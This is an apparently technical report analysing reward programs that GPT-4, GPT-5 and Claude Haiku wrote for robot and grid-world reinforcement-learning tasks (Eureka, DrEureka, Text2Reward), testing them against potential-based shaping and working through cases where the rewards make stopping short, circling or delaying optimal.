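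In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 programs independently. For each program that runs, Eureka trains one agent with PPO and scores it with the task's *fitness function*. For turning an object in a robot hand, the fitness function counts how many target orientations the object reaches in a row. For most of the two-handed tasks, it only checks whether a distance or angle has passed a threshold.

Eureka returns the best program to GPT-4 with a log of how the task score and each reward component changed during training. The prompt includes advice to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changed. In one example, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible, and a reward for posture stayed between 3.02 and 3.33 throughout training. GPT-4 concluded that this term had little influence. It made the posture and velocity terms less steep and added a penalty for large actions, and the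 score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

For each task, Eureka makes five runs of five rounds and can try up to 400 programs. The final program replaces the training reward, so a tester has to choose a reference reward. The fitness function is the natural choice because Eureka uses it to judge programs.

### What the printed programs contain

Ma and colleagues do not classify the terms in their programs, so the counts below come from reading the printed code. The table also covers four human-written rewards for tasks in the same benchmarks. Three are in the Eureka paper. The fourth, for a four-legged robot called Ant, is in Rofunc, a robot-learning library that contains a copy of the simulator's code. A product of several factors counts as one term, and a constant counts as a function of the state.

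| Kind of term | Generated (15 programs) | Human-written (4 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Function of the current state, on every step | 41 | 12 |
| Velocity, on every step | 11 | 0 |
| Penalty for actions or energy, on every step | 6 | 2 |
| Cost of a fall that ends the episode | 5 | 1 |
| One-time bonus for success | 0 | 0 |
| Difference between successive states | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 63 | 16 |

The sample is small and not random. The 15 programs cover six of the 29 tasks, and five of the programs are successive revisions of one humanoid reward, so the same terms recur. Without those five programs, 24 terms remain, of which 19 are functions of the state, 4 depend on velocity and 1 penalises actions. Still, none of the terms is a difference between successive states.

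The format partly explains this, because a program can use only the environment's own variables. In most tasks these describe the present moment, so the program has no earlier potential to subtract. The humanoid task is an exception, because its observation code provides "potentials" and "prev_potentials", the current and previous values of a distance measure. Five of the seven humanoid programs list both as inputs, but none of them uses either.

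Some velocity terms are nearly differences of potentials. Velocity in a fixed direction is the change in position during a time step divided by the step's duration, so a reward proportional to it lacks only the discount factor. But two of the humanoid programs reward the exponential of velocity, which favours bursts of speed. Under the first, a robot that spends half its time running at 6 metres per second and half standing still earns an average of about 202 per step. A robot that runs steadily at 3 metres per second covers the same distance but earns about 20. Under GPT-4's revision, the robot that runs in bursts earns only about a fifth more than the steady one. The other five programs reward velocity in the direction the robot is facing, so running in a circle earns as much as running straight.

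Some terms don't do what their labels suggest. In two of the programs for turning an object, GPT-4 added a penalty for high rotation speed that is largest just above a threshold and then shrinks. With the threshold at 5 radians per second, the penalty is about 0.37 at 5.1 and 0.007 at 5.5, so an object spinning much too fast is barely penalized. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 when GPT-4 added this term. In four of the humanoid programs, a penalty for having both feet off the ground uses the forces on two joints instead of the foot sensors, which are further down the list of observations. A tester therefore has to check what the code computes rather than rely on its comments.

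### One program through the test

The simplest printed program has a single term. It trains a robot hand to turn an object to a target orientation, with a reward that is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 as the orientation error grows. The fitness function counts a success when the error drops below 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The environment then sets a new random target.

The waiting check applies if the hand can hold the object still. With γ = 0.99, holding it at a closeness of 0.90 implies a potential of −0.90/0.01 = −90, and holding it at 0.92 implies −92. The reward for turning the object from the first position to the second should therefore be 0.99 × (−92) + 90 = −1.08. The program gives about 0.9, so it fails the check.

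The bound on the loss rules out almost nothing here, so we have to compare policies directly. If the task reward is 1 for each target reached, the difference between the program's output and this reward varies over a range about 1 wide. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound then allows a loss of about 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 successes.

If the hand turns the object to within 0.11 radians of the target and holds it there, closeness is about 0.985 and the program gives almost its maximum reward on every step. Turning the object a little further would count as a success, but it would also bring a new target, probably far away. At 90 degrees from the new target, closeness is only about 0.05. Each orientation also has two equivalent numerical codes, and the program counts only one as correct, so even a correct orientation can earn almost nothing. If the hand can hold the object steady, its best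 policy under this program is therefore to stop just short of the target and never succeed.

The agent didn't learn this policy. In the training log, its average closeness stayed between about 0.30 and 0.34 after the first checkpoint, while its successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. Holding the object just short of a target would have earned about three times as much reward. The program's optimal policy therefore differs from the task's, but training still produced a useful agent.

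A one-time bonus for success could have fixed the program. At its last checkpoint, the agent's episodes lasted about 434 steps, so it reached a target roughly every 49 steps. It earned about 0.32 per step, 0.665 less than it would have earned by holding the object. The bonus would have to exceed 0.665 × 49, or about 33, for reaching targets at that pace to earn more than stopping short. A more skilful agent would need a smaller bonus.

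A per-step reward does less harm when the task is to reach a state and stay there. One program for opening a cabinet drawer includes exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. The fitness function requires x to exceed 0.39. At that point this term gives about 2,400 per step, while the other two terms add at most 1 each. If the episode continues after the drawer opens, the best policy is to open it as far as possible and leave it open, which also satisfies the fitness function. The term would be harmful if the episode ended at 0.39, because the best policy would then be to stop at, say, 0.38 and collect about 2,000 on every step.

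### The human-written rewards

The human-written rewards for the two-handed tasks contain the same kinds of terms as the generated ones. One of them is for catching an object, and its reward is the exponential of

−10 × distance − 0.2 × rotation error.

GPT-4 changed the 10 in this reward to 12.5 and the 0.2 to 0.1, but kept the form the same. The success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.64. Both versions are per-step functions of the state, so both fail the test. The revision gives less weight to rotation, which the fitness function for this task ignores. A large difference in score can therefore come from a better match with the fitness function or from easier learning, without any change in the kind of reward.

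In another task, the robot pours from a kettle into a bucket. The human-written reward adds 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance from spout to bucket, but only when both hands are close to their handles. If d is 0.5 metres, this term is −0.5, so the robot loses half a point by taking hold of both objects too early. GPT-4 changed the term to 1 − 2d, which is negative only when d is more than 0.5 metres, and made its weight five times as large. The success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.91. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at building rewards from them.

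The reward for Ant is the only one that uses a difference between successive states. Its potential is minus the distance to a point 1,000 metres ahead, divided by the length of a simulation step. The program subtracts the previous potential from the current one, without a discount factor, so the result is the robot's speed towards that point. The humanoid task in Rofunc sets up the same potential, and the fitness functions for both robots also measure the change in distance over a step.

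Adding the discount factor would make this term satisfy the theorem, but the term would no longer favour running. If the simulator takes 60 steps per second, the potential starts at −60,000. With γ = 0.99, a robot standing still at the start would earn 600 per step, and over an endless episode every policy would earn the same discounted total of 60,000. Without the discount factor, standing still earns nothing and running at 5 metres per second earns 5 per step. Since the task is to run as fast as possible, this term is better understood as the task reward than as shaping. The reward for Ant also includes terms that don't have the potential form: 0.5 per step for not falling, bonuses for staying upright and facing the right way, and penalties for effort.

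### What the scores and correlations show

Ma and colleagues report that agents trained on Eureka's rewards outperformed those trained on human-written rewards in 83% of the 29 tasks. The average improvement was 52%, after they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 times the human result so that a few very large gains would not dominate the average. GPT-4's first attempts were often worse than the human-written rewards, but its rewards improved over the rounds. GPT-4 did worse with two rounds' worth of attempts and no feedback than with two rounds and feedback.

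These results show that the programs train useful agents, but not which policy is optimal under each program, as the example of the hand that could have stopped just short of the target shows. A better score also doesn't show that a program is closer to the task reward than the human-written reward is, since an agent may learn more easily from the program for other reasons. The comparison may even favour the human-written rewards, because the researchers kept training settings that had been tuned for those rewards.

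Ma and colleagues also measured the correlation between the generated and human-written rewards on nine of the tasks, using the transitions that agents encountered while training on Eureka's programs. Most of the correlations were weak, and many of the weakly correlated programs trained better agents than the human rewards did. The drawer program had a correlation of −0.30, yet its gain over training directly on the fitness function was about twelve times the gain from the human reward. Correlations tended to be lower on harder tasks, which the researchers attribute to human rewards being further from optimal there.

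But two rewards can be negatively correlated and still favour the same policies. In the earlier DoorKey example with a potential of 2 for carrying the key, the task reward is 1 on the 20th and last step and 0 on the others. With shaping, the reward is 0 on the first nine steps, 1.98 for the pickup on the 10th, −0.02 on each of the next nine and −1 on the last. Over this episode, the two rewards have a correlation of −0.48, but the theorem guarantees that they have the same optimal policies.

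Conversely, highly correlated rewards can have different optimal policies. Adding the earlier bonus of 0.02 for each step that begins with the key gives a reward whose correlation with the task reward is 0.999 over the same 20 steps. But without a time limit, this bonus makes it optimal never to finish. A more informative comparison would first have to remove differences of potential form, as EPIC does, and then include transitions from policies that exploit the bonus.

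### Selection as a safeguard

Eureka's defenders could argue that it doesn't need policy invariance. If a program teaches an agent to collect bonuses instead of doing the task, the agent gets a low score, which Eureka compares with the scores from up to 15 other programs in the same round. The score also measures the policy that training actually produces, whereas the theorem covers only the optimal policy. For someone who needs one working policy in one simulator, this score may be the more relevant evidence.

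This defence holds only for the training that Eureka carried out. The score printed for each program is the highest that the agent reached at any point in training, so if the agent later learned to stop just short of its targets, its earlier successes would still determine the score. Longer training or a stronger algorithm could find policies that the original run missed. Booth and colleagues found that rankings can also change with the discount factor. Each candidate gets only one training run, so luck may partly determine which one wins a round. Eureka trains five agents on the final program, which gives a fairer estimate of its score but doesn't recheck the earlier choices.

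A second limit is that selection responds only to what the fitness function measures. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the numerical feedback for the humanoid with a person's comments. The first program produced something like forward squat jumps. After the person asked for running, the next program produced a duck walk with a low torso, and the one after that made the robot hop on one foot. All of these gaits move the robot forward, which is all the usual fitness function rewards. Twenty users compared videos of the final agent and the best agent from ordinary Eureka. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, although it ran a little slower.

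### Adding what the score leaves out

Selection can work against a requirement that the score omits. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that a robot can often score higher in simulation by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so selection tends to favour programs without safety terms. Their system, DrEureka, adds safety instructions to the prompt so that GPT-4 includes such terms from the start. For a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second, the instructions specified a steady, level torso at a particular height and smooth leg movements within the joints' limits.

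The resulting program multiplies five factors, each between 0 and 1, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. If any joint exceeds its limit, the whole reward for that step is zero. Without the safety instructions, the winning program still penalised jerky actions and rotation, but it had no terms for height, level posture or joint limits.

The researchers tested the policies on a real robot along a 5-metre track. The policy from ordinary Eureka did not move forward, while policies trained on the DrEureka reward travelled 4.17 metres on average. Neither group had trained with randomised physics, so the difference comes from the reward. DrEureka also has GPT-4 choose ranges for friction, mass and other physical properties, which are varied during training to prepare the robot for the real world. This raised the average distance to 4.64 metres, and the best policy completed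 the track in every trial. Policies trained with a reward and physics settings designed by people travelled 4.17 metres.

These safety terms are supposed to change the optimal policy. If the simulated score is highest for a violent gait, a term in the potential form would leave that gait optimal. Failing the test is a warning when the task reward is complete, but it can be what the designer wants when the task reward leaves something out. Designers then have to decide how much weight to give each safety term. Neither the theorem nor the simulation score, which depended only on speed, can determine those weights.

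The problem persists with more capable language models. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka with GPT-5 on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. On the tabletop tasks, agents trained on its rewards succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 74% for agents trained on dense human-written rewards. On the humanoid tasks, they succeeded 52% of the time but often ignored the instructions. For example, the robot threw a package to a target when told to walk up to it and push it there.

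Throwing the package counts as success because the benchmark checks only where it ends up. If that check is the task reward, throwing may well be the optimal policy, since discounting favours getting the package there sooner. Potential-based shaping would then keep throwing optimal.

Lee and colleagues' own system, Reward Design Agent, instead selects programs using scores from GPT-5, which divides the instruction into subtasks and scores each one from videos of the trained agents. The system keeps the program with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises its code to correct failures in the videos. In one round, the robot pushed the package with its torso, so GPT-5 multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact from both hands. The revised term is still a per-step reward, but the robot can no longer earn it by pushing with its torso alone.

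On the four humanoid tasks, this system succeeded 42% of the time, less often than Eureka, but followed the instructions more closely. It scored 0.70 for alignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for Eureka. In a test on two of the 16 tasks, adding the video analysis to a version of Eureka raised the alignment score from 0.35 to 0.82. Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned these scores by rating videos of the agents. It may make some of the same mistakes as the GPT-5 model that guided the selection. The humanoid results also cover only four tasks, with three training runs each.

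## Text2Reward: staged dense rewards for robot manipulation

Eureka finds a good reward program by training agents on many candidates. Text2Reward relies more on the prompt, which gives GPT-4 a description of the robot and its surroundings, advice on reward design and sometimes an example written by an expert. Xie and colleagues print 19 generated programs, along with expert-written programs for six of the tasks. Most of them reward the robot on every step for being close to its goal. Such a reward can make it optimal to stop just short of the goal, depending largely on whether success ends the episode.

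### From an instruction to a program

The prompt describes the environment as a set of Python classes. For a task with cubes, the classes give the position of the robot's hand, the position and velocity of each cube, and a function that checks whether the gripper is holding something. The prompt also lists the usual parts of a manipulation reward: the distance from the gripper to the object, the gap between the object's state and its goal, and a penalty for large actions. It recommends a "staged" reward written with nested if-else statements. None of this advice mentions comparing one step with the next.

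In the zero-shot version, GPT-4 works from this prompt alone. In the few-shot version, the system also adds to the prompt the reward program for the most similar instruction in a library, but never the expert's program for the task itself. If the code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and corrects the program. This lowered the share of faulty programs from about 10% to almost none, but it can't detect a program that runs and rewards the wrong thing.

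The few-shot program for Pick Cube, in which a robot arm carries a cube to a point in space, is an example of a staged reward. Let d be the distance from gripper to cube and g the distance from cube to goal, both in metres. At each step, the program gives 1 − tanh(5d), which approaches 1 as the gripper nears the cube. If the robot is holding the cube, the program adds 0.25 for the grasp and 1 − tanh(5g) for closeness to the goal. It also subtracts a small penalty for actions. Once the cube is within 2 cm of the goal and the robot is still, the program returns 2.25 instead of this total.

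### Results on manipulation and locomotion

Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on 17 manipulation tasks. Seven come from ManiSkill2, a benchmark in which simulated robots stack cubes, turn taps and push chairs. The other ten come from Meta-World, where an arm does tabletop jobs such as closing drawers and pressing buttons. The researchers tuned the training settings for the expert-written rewards and used the same settings for the generated ones. On 13 of the 17 tasks, agents trained on generated rewards matched or beat those trained on expert rewards in success rate and learning speed. On four tasks, the agents trained on generated rewards did better on one of the two measures.

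The researchers also asked for six movements that had no expert-written reward, such as a back flip for a one-legged robot and waving a leg for a four-legged one. They watched videos of 100 attempts at each movement and judged 94% to 100% successful, depending on the movement.

The zero-shot version failed on Push Chair, where a two-armed robot pushes a swivel chair to a target, but the few-shot version succeeded. Neither version reliably solved Stack Cube at the first attempt. Stages seem to matter for the harder tasks. When Xie and colleagues removed every if-else statement from the expert programs, agents failed on three tasks, though on three simpler ones they still did about as well as with zero-shot rewards.

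### Classifying the terms

The counts below come from reading all the printed code, which covers 11 tasks but none from Meta-World. Each component that a program adds to its total counts as one term. A stage score and its constants together count as one term, and a line inside a loop counts once.

| Kind of term | Generated (19 programs) | Expert-written (6 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Function of the current state, including velocity, on every step | 84 | 30 |
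| Penalty for actions, on every step | 12 | 1 |
| Difference between successive states | 0 | 1 |
| Discounted difference of a potential | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 96 | 32 |

None of the 128 terms has the potential form. Six of the generated terms and three of the expert ones reward complete success, so they could count as the task reward instead of shaping. The action penalties fail the waiting check because a robot at rest receives no penalty in any state. The sample is small and its programs are not independent. For instance, the zero-shot programs for opening a cabinet door and a cabinet drawer are identical, and three of the 19 programs are successive versions of the same Stack Cube program.

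Only the expert program for turning a tap rewards a difference between successive states. It stores the angle left to turn at the previous step and gives 5 × tanh(2x), where x is the decrease in that angle since then. For small movements this is about 10x, which is a difference of potentials without the discount factor. For large movements the reward flattens out, so ten steps of 0.1 radians forward earn 9.9 in total, while a single step of one radian back loses only 4.8. A real robot probably couldn't turn the handle that far in one step.

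GPT-4 could have stored earlier values too, since its programs have access to the same kind of environment object. One few-shot program has a variable called "qpos_change", but it measures the remaining gap to the target position rather than the change in position, because the code subtracts the target position from the current one. The accompanying comment is about encouraging the drawer to move.

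### What GPT-4 copied from the experts

The few-shot programs follow the experts' code closely, including its numbers. The expert program for Lift Cube gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, and the one for Pick Cube gives 5 and 1. The generated programs have these pairs of values swapped between the two tasks. Xie and colleagues cite the new weights in Pick Cube as a sign that language models can tune a reward's parameters. A simpler explanation is that the system retrieved each task's expert program as the example for the other, and GPT-4 copied the numbers.

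Experts put a lot of work into these rewards. Mu, Liu and Su (2024) report in *DrS* that the expert reward for opening a cabinet door has over 100 lines of code and 10 candidate terms. Their method learns a reward from examples of success and failure. Like many staged programs, it gives every state in a later stage a higher reward per step than any state in an earlier one. The reward is the stage number plus a learned term between −1/3 and 1/3, so the rewards of different stages never overlap.

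Meta-World's experts developed their per-step rewards differently. In the first version of the benchmark, they wrote one reward for picking up an object and placing it behind a wall, then removed steps to fit the other tasks. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+* that, for some tasks, optimising the resulting reward would never produce a policy with a high success rate. The benchmark's developers therefore wrote new rewards for all 50 tasks.

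The new rewards score each condition, such as "the gripper is around the object", between 0 and 1. They often combine two scores a and b as ab/(a + b − ab), which equals a when b is 1, so a condition that the robot has fully met no longer affects the reward. They then multiply the result by 10. The developers wanted to avoid movements that only the reward function could explain, which is close to the aim of policy invariance. But they also required that rewards not depend on earlier states, which rules out useful potential-form terms. The robot's observations include the positions from the previous step, so these terms would have been possible without that requirement.

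### Stopping short of the goal

Suppose a robot earns r on every step for holding an object next to its goal, and a bonus B for completing the task. If success ends the episode, the robot earns nothing afterwards, because a terminal state has a value of 0 (Farama Foundation, *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*). Finishing now is then worth B, while holding the object next to the goal forever is worth r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With r = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, holding is worth 90, so finishing is better only if B exceeds 90. The threshold is the same if the alternative is finishing one step later, which is worth 0.9 + 0.99B.

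If the episode instead continues after success and the robot earns 1 on every step at the goal, staying there is worth 100 and stopping short is worth 90. The robot should therefore go to the goal and stay there, even though the advantage is only 0.1 per step, provided it doesn't lose too much reward on the way.

The same program can give different total rewards depending on whether the episode ends at success. A line that returns 1 for success gives the robot that reward once if the episode ends, and on every later step if it doesn't. The near-goal reward violates the potential form either way, but it changes the best policy only when reaching the goal cuts off further reward.

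The discount factor also affects the threshold. Xie and colleagues used 0.95 or 0.85 for ManiSkill2, depending on the learning algorithm, which lowers the threshold from 90 to 18 or 6. Most of the programs' success rewards are still too small. The table gives the most reward a robot can earn while avoiding success, assuming its gripper is exactly at the program's target position.

| Program | Reward per step short of success | Value of staying there (γ = 0.95) | Value of staying there (γ = 0.85) | Reward for success |
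|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Cube, few-shot, cube 3 cm from the goal | 2.10 | 42 | 14 | 2.25 |
| Pick Cube, expert, cube 3 cm from the goal | 2.85 | 57 | 19 | 5 |
| Turn Faucet, expert, handle almost at its target | about 4 | 80 | 27 | 10 |
| Stack Cube, first version, cube in place but still held | 3 | 60 | 20 | 5 |

If success ended the episode, stopping short of it would be the better policy under all four programs. If the episode continued after success, success would give more reward per step in every row, so the robot should complete the task.

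### How the benchmarks end their episodes

Meta-World's episodes run for a fixed number of steps. The official evaluation loop from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, runs the whole episode, and EnvPool, a library that includes the Meta-World tasks, sets the limit at 500 steps. The current expert rewards reach their maximum of 10 when the robot has solved the task, according to *Meta-World* (2019). Reaching the goal and staying there is therefore the best policy in the long run, even though these rewards fail the test for the potential form. It is also the best policy for any generated program that gives its highest reward at the goal.

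The current version of ManiSkill ends an episode early by default when the robot succeeds or fails, according to its *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*. Users can turn this off so that only the time limit ends an episode. Xie and colleagues followed the default settings of ManiSkill2, the earlier version, but don't state whether success ended their training episodes.

If it did, 12 of the 15 generated manipulation programs would reward stopping short more than finishing. The three exceptions are the few-shot programs for the cabinet door, the cabinet drawer and the chair. Their rewards start from −10 or −20, so at any realistic distance the robot loses reward on every step until it finishes, and ending the episode stops the losses. The expert programs for the cabinet tasks use a similar offset. In an endless task, a constant offset would not affect the optimal policies.

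None of the zero-shot programs has this protection, so GPT-4 probably copied it from its examples along with everything else. The protection could also backfire if knocking over the chair ended the episode as a failure, because a robot that was losing reward on every step might do best to knock the chair over, like the agents that stepped into lava.

### Programs that reward the wrong state

Some of the zero-shot programs have problems that don't depend on how episodes end. In Lift Cube, the robot has to raise a cube by 0.2 metres. The cube's centre starts 0.02 metres above the table, so the expert program counts a success only when the centre reaches 0.22 metres. The zero-shot program leaves out the starting height. The robot earns 0.2 per step for holding the cube still at 0.20 metres but only 0.194 at 0.22 metres, so its best policy is to stop 0.02 metres too low. The same expression could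 not have changed the best policy if it had been used as a potential alongside a reward for success.

The zero-shot program for the cabinet drawer gives 1 on every step that the drawer is "static", whether open or closed, and subtracts 0.4 times the distance it still has to open. Whether this reward favours opening the drawer depends on how the program checks for "static", so a tester has to look inside the functions that a program calls. Suppose the drawer has to open by 0.3 metres, which takes ten steps, and γ = 0.95. If the drawer counts as static only when completely still, leaving it closed is worth 0.88/0.05 = 17.6, while opening it is worth about 11.5. The expert program, however, counts speeds of up to 0.1 as still. If the generated program's check has the same limit, the robot can open the drawer slowly without losing the reward, and opening it is better.

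The Push Chair program has the same problem as the bicycle. According to a comment in the code, the reward increases with the chair's speed towards its target, but the code divides by the chair's speed, so only the direction counts. Each step towards the target adds up to 0.3 to the reward and each step away subtracts up to 0.3, however far the chair moves. By repeatedly pushing the chair slowly forward for nine steps and pulling it back in one, a robot could average 0.24 per step from this term indefinitely. The program also penalises distance from the target, so the robot would earn the most by doing this near the target, where the chair might still count as delivered. This is the task on which the zero-shot version failed, but Xie and colleagues don't report whether this term was the cause.

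### What human feedback repaired

Text2Reward can also revise a program after training. A person who sees only videos and the learning curve describes what went wrong, and GPT-4 rewrites the code. Xie and colleagues tried this on Stack Cube, where the robot has to put one cube on another and let go. After the first round of training, the person reported that the robot stacked the cube but didn't release it.

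The hovering example predicts this behavior if success ends the episode, since the first version gives up to 3 per step for holding the cube in place and 5 for success. If the episode continues, letting go eventually earns more per step, but the robot gets only about 1 per step while the released cube settles. With γ = 0.95, letting go is worthwhile if the cube settles within 13 steps, but with γ = 0.85 it has to settle within 4 steps. So the robot may have been following its best policy, or it may not have learned that letting go would earn more reward.

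GPT-4's first revision of the reward suggests that episodes continued after success. It gives about 5 per step while the cube is in place but still held, and 10 when the robot lets go. If success ended the episode, holding on would be worth about 100 at γ = 0.95 and letting go only 10, so the robot would have even more reason to hold on than before. Yet it completed the task some of the time after this revision, and the success rate of few-shot programs rose from zero to one over two rounds of feedback. These results are easier to explain if the robot kept receiving 10 per step after letting go.

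The feedback changed the amounts and conditions of the reward terms, but every term in all three versions is a per-step function of the current state. Both revisions also include a bonus of 3 for letting go of the cube, but it is inside a block that runs only while the robot is holding the cube. The code can never add this bonus, only the matching penalty of 3 for holding on.

In another test, the instruction was for a four-legged robot to lie down. The person giving feedback wanted its torso the other way up, and GPT-4 wrote a new reward that produced this pose. The feedback changed the task itself, as DrEureka's safety instructions did.

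### What success rates can reveal

As with Eureka, a high success rate doesn't show that success is optimal under the reward program. The researchers counted all 100 back flip attempts as successful, but the program for that task rewards forward speed and fast rotation of the foot joint in either direction, and has no term for completing a flip. A robot might be able to earn much of this reward by moving its foot back and forth.

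A low success rate doesn't show that the program's optimal policy is wrong, either. McLean and colleagues trained the same algorithms on the old and new versions of Meta-World's expert rewards. One algorithm's success rate on ten tasks was 26.2% with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones. Neither version is potential-based. The researchers think the new rewards work better mainly because their scale is similar across tasks, which makes values easier to learn.

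The result also depends on how the benchmark counts success. ManiSkill can record whether a robot succeeded at any point in an episode or whether it was succeeding at the end. A robot trained on the zero-shot Lift Cube program might lift the cube past the height the program rewards most, briefly cross the success threshold, and then let the cube sink back. That episode would count as a success only on the first measure.

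To find out why an agent fails, a tester can run the reward program on recordings of the failure and of a success, using the benchmark's own rule for ending episodes. The successful recording could come from a scripted robot, for instance. If the failure has the higher discounted return, longer training may not help. If the success has the higher return, the failure isn't optimal, and the agent may only need more training or better exploration.

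## Generated rewards in grid worlds: when repeated bonuses defeat the task

The reward functions in the study by Wang and colleagues add bonuses to an existing task reward, unlike Eureka's and Text2Reward's programs. Agents trained on the task reward alone therefore show what happens without the bonuses.

### Ten functions for each task

The researchers trained agents with five rewards on nine MiniGrid tasks and four tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The first was the task reward alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the second in a single attempt and produced the third by revising its code after short training runs. The fourth was hand-written, and the fifth, random network distillation (RND), adds a bonus for unfamiliar states. Nearly all the main results are averages over ten runs. Haiku wrote a new function for each run, so its averages cover ten functions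 per task. The table gives success rates over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes.

| Task | Task reward only | Generated once | Generated and revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
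| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Functions written in one attempt helped most on tasks where agents rarely reached the goal by chance. They hurt performance on FourRooms and on the small DoorKey grid, which agents could solve without help. The drop on FourRooms is about three times its standard error, but the researchers did not include it in the twelve comparisons they singled out for testing. On LavaGap, where the robot must pass through a gap in a strip of lava, agents averaged 64.3% success with these functions and 64.4% with the task reward alone. On the two remaining grid tasks, no reward brought success above 1%.

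Success on the larger DoorKey grid averaged 58.3%, but most of the functions must have worked either nearly always or hardly ever. The ten results have a standard deviation of 47.3 points, close to the maximum of about 52 for ten percentages with this average. To find out whether luck in training was responsible, the researchers trained agents on every combination of five functions and five random seeds. The choice of function accounted for 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty interval 66% to 100%). On KeyCorridor, where the robot has to find a key and fetch a ball from behind a locked door, it accounted for 50% (interval 0% to 90%).

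### What the model wrote

The prompt contained instructions to start with the original reward, add one-time bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 for subgoals, and keep them small compared with the goal reward of about 1. Each reward function has a memory that lasts for one episode, so it can record that it has already given a bonus. It could also store the previous state's potential, so this format, unlike Eureka's, allows potential-based shaping, but the prompt does not mention potentials. Wang and colleagues describe the one-time bonuses as rough approximations to potential-based shaping that do not guarantee policy invariance.

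They print two functions from one run on the 8×8 DoorKey grid, Haiku's first attempt and its final revision.

| Term | First attempt | Final revision |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key, once | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Opening the door, once | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Holding the key while the door is unopened, every step | 0.01 | none |
| Last fifth of the time limit, every step | −0.02 | none |
| More than 60 steps in the same square, every further step | none | −0.05 |

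None of these seven terms has the potential form. The third row also goes against the prompt, which asked for bonuses that the robot could collect only once.

The final function also records how far right the robot has travelled. The researchers list this tracking among the improvements that guide exploration, but in the printed code it never affects the reward. An agent trained on this function succeeded 99% of the time, so two one-time bonuses and a penalty for standing still were enough in this run.

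### A bonus for every forward step

We need the exact goal reward to work out which policies these functions favour. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, a robot that reaches the goal receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken)/(step limit). The usual limit on the 8×8 grid is 640 steps. Finishing on the 25th step therefore earns 0.965, and finishing on the last step earns 0.1.

One generated function for this grid, which the researchers describe but do not print, gave 0.02 for every forward action. The trained agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. With γ = 0.99, a robot that did nothing but move forward would collect

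0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2.0

if the episode never ended, and the time limit reduces this by only 0.003. If the function rewards the action itself, whether or not the robot moves, pushing against a wall is enough. Suppose that a robot finishes in 25 steps and that 17 of them are forward actions spread evenly along the way. It collects about 0.30 in bonuses and a discounted 0.76 for the goal, or 1.06 in total. Heading straight for the goal is therefore no longer the best policy.

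Walking in circles earns less than pushing against a wall because the agent also has to turn. A loop with twelve moves and four turns is worth about 1.5, which is still more than finishing. The smallest circle, with a turn after every move, is worth about 1.0, slightly less than finishing. The bonus therefore changed the best policy, but the researchers do not report the size of the agent's circles, so it is unclear whether they were worth more than reaching the goal.

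Wang and colleagues call this failure *reward flooding*, in which rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly outweigh the reward for completing the task. The loss bound permits this failure, since a term with a range of 0.02 can cause a loss of up to 2.0 at this discount factor.

Flooding also makes training logs misleading. A robot that chose among its seven actions at random would move forward about 91 times in a full episode and collect a total reward of 1.8 without discounting, while the robot that finishes in 25 steps collects about 1.3. Comparing total reward per episode would therefore make the random robot look better.

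People have written similar bonuses for MiniGrid. The thesis *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) trains an agent on a series of tasks. In some experiments, the reward on every step includes the value that the agent learned for that state on the previous task. If that value is 0.9 beside the goal, waiting there is worth 90, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. Waiting was worth the same amount to the robot arm that stopped next to its goal. The learned values would have been safe if used as a potential that was set to zero at the goal.

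### A bonus for holding the key

Haiku's first attempt gives a bonus of 0.01 for holding the key, just below 1/99, the threshold found earlier for a robot that earns a bonus on every step with the key. But that calculation assumed that the bonus continued until the robot reached the goal. In the printed function, the bonus stops when the door opens, so a robot that opens the door also gives up the bonuses for the walk from the door to the goal.

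Suppose the robot is at the door with the key, ready to open it on step 15, and would reach the goal ten steps later. The goal reward of 0.965 is worth 0.87 after discounting. Keeping the door shut for the rest of the episode is worth about 0.99, after subtracting the penalties near the time limit. With the holding bonus alone, the best policy would be never to open the door. The one-time bonus of 0.25 for opening it raises the value of finishing to 1.12, so the robot should open the door.

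At every step, the correct action is only slightly better than waiting. If the robot waits one step before opening the door, it gains 0.01 but receives all other rewards a step later, which leaves it 0.0025 worse off. Under the task reward alone, the same delay would leave it 0.010 worse off. The function still ranks the two actions correctly, but the learning algorithm has to detect a difference only a quarter as large.

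The result also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, which Forbes and colleagues used on the same grid, keeping the door shut is worth about 1.76 and opening it at once about 1.17, so the same code would reward the robot for holding on to the key.

Without discounting, the robot earns more by delaying, because each extra step with the key earns 0.01 and lowers the goal reward by only 0.0014. The best plan is to hold the key until step 501, open the door on step 502 and reach the goal on step 512, just before the late penalty begins. This earns 5.40 from step 15 onwards, compared with 1.21 for finishing promptly. The robot would still succeed in every episode, so its success rate would not show that the bonus had changed the best policy.

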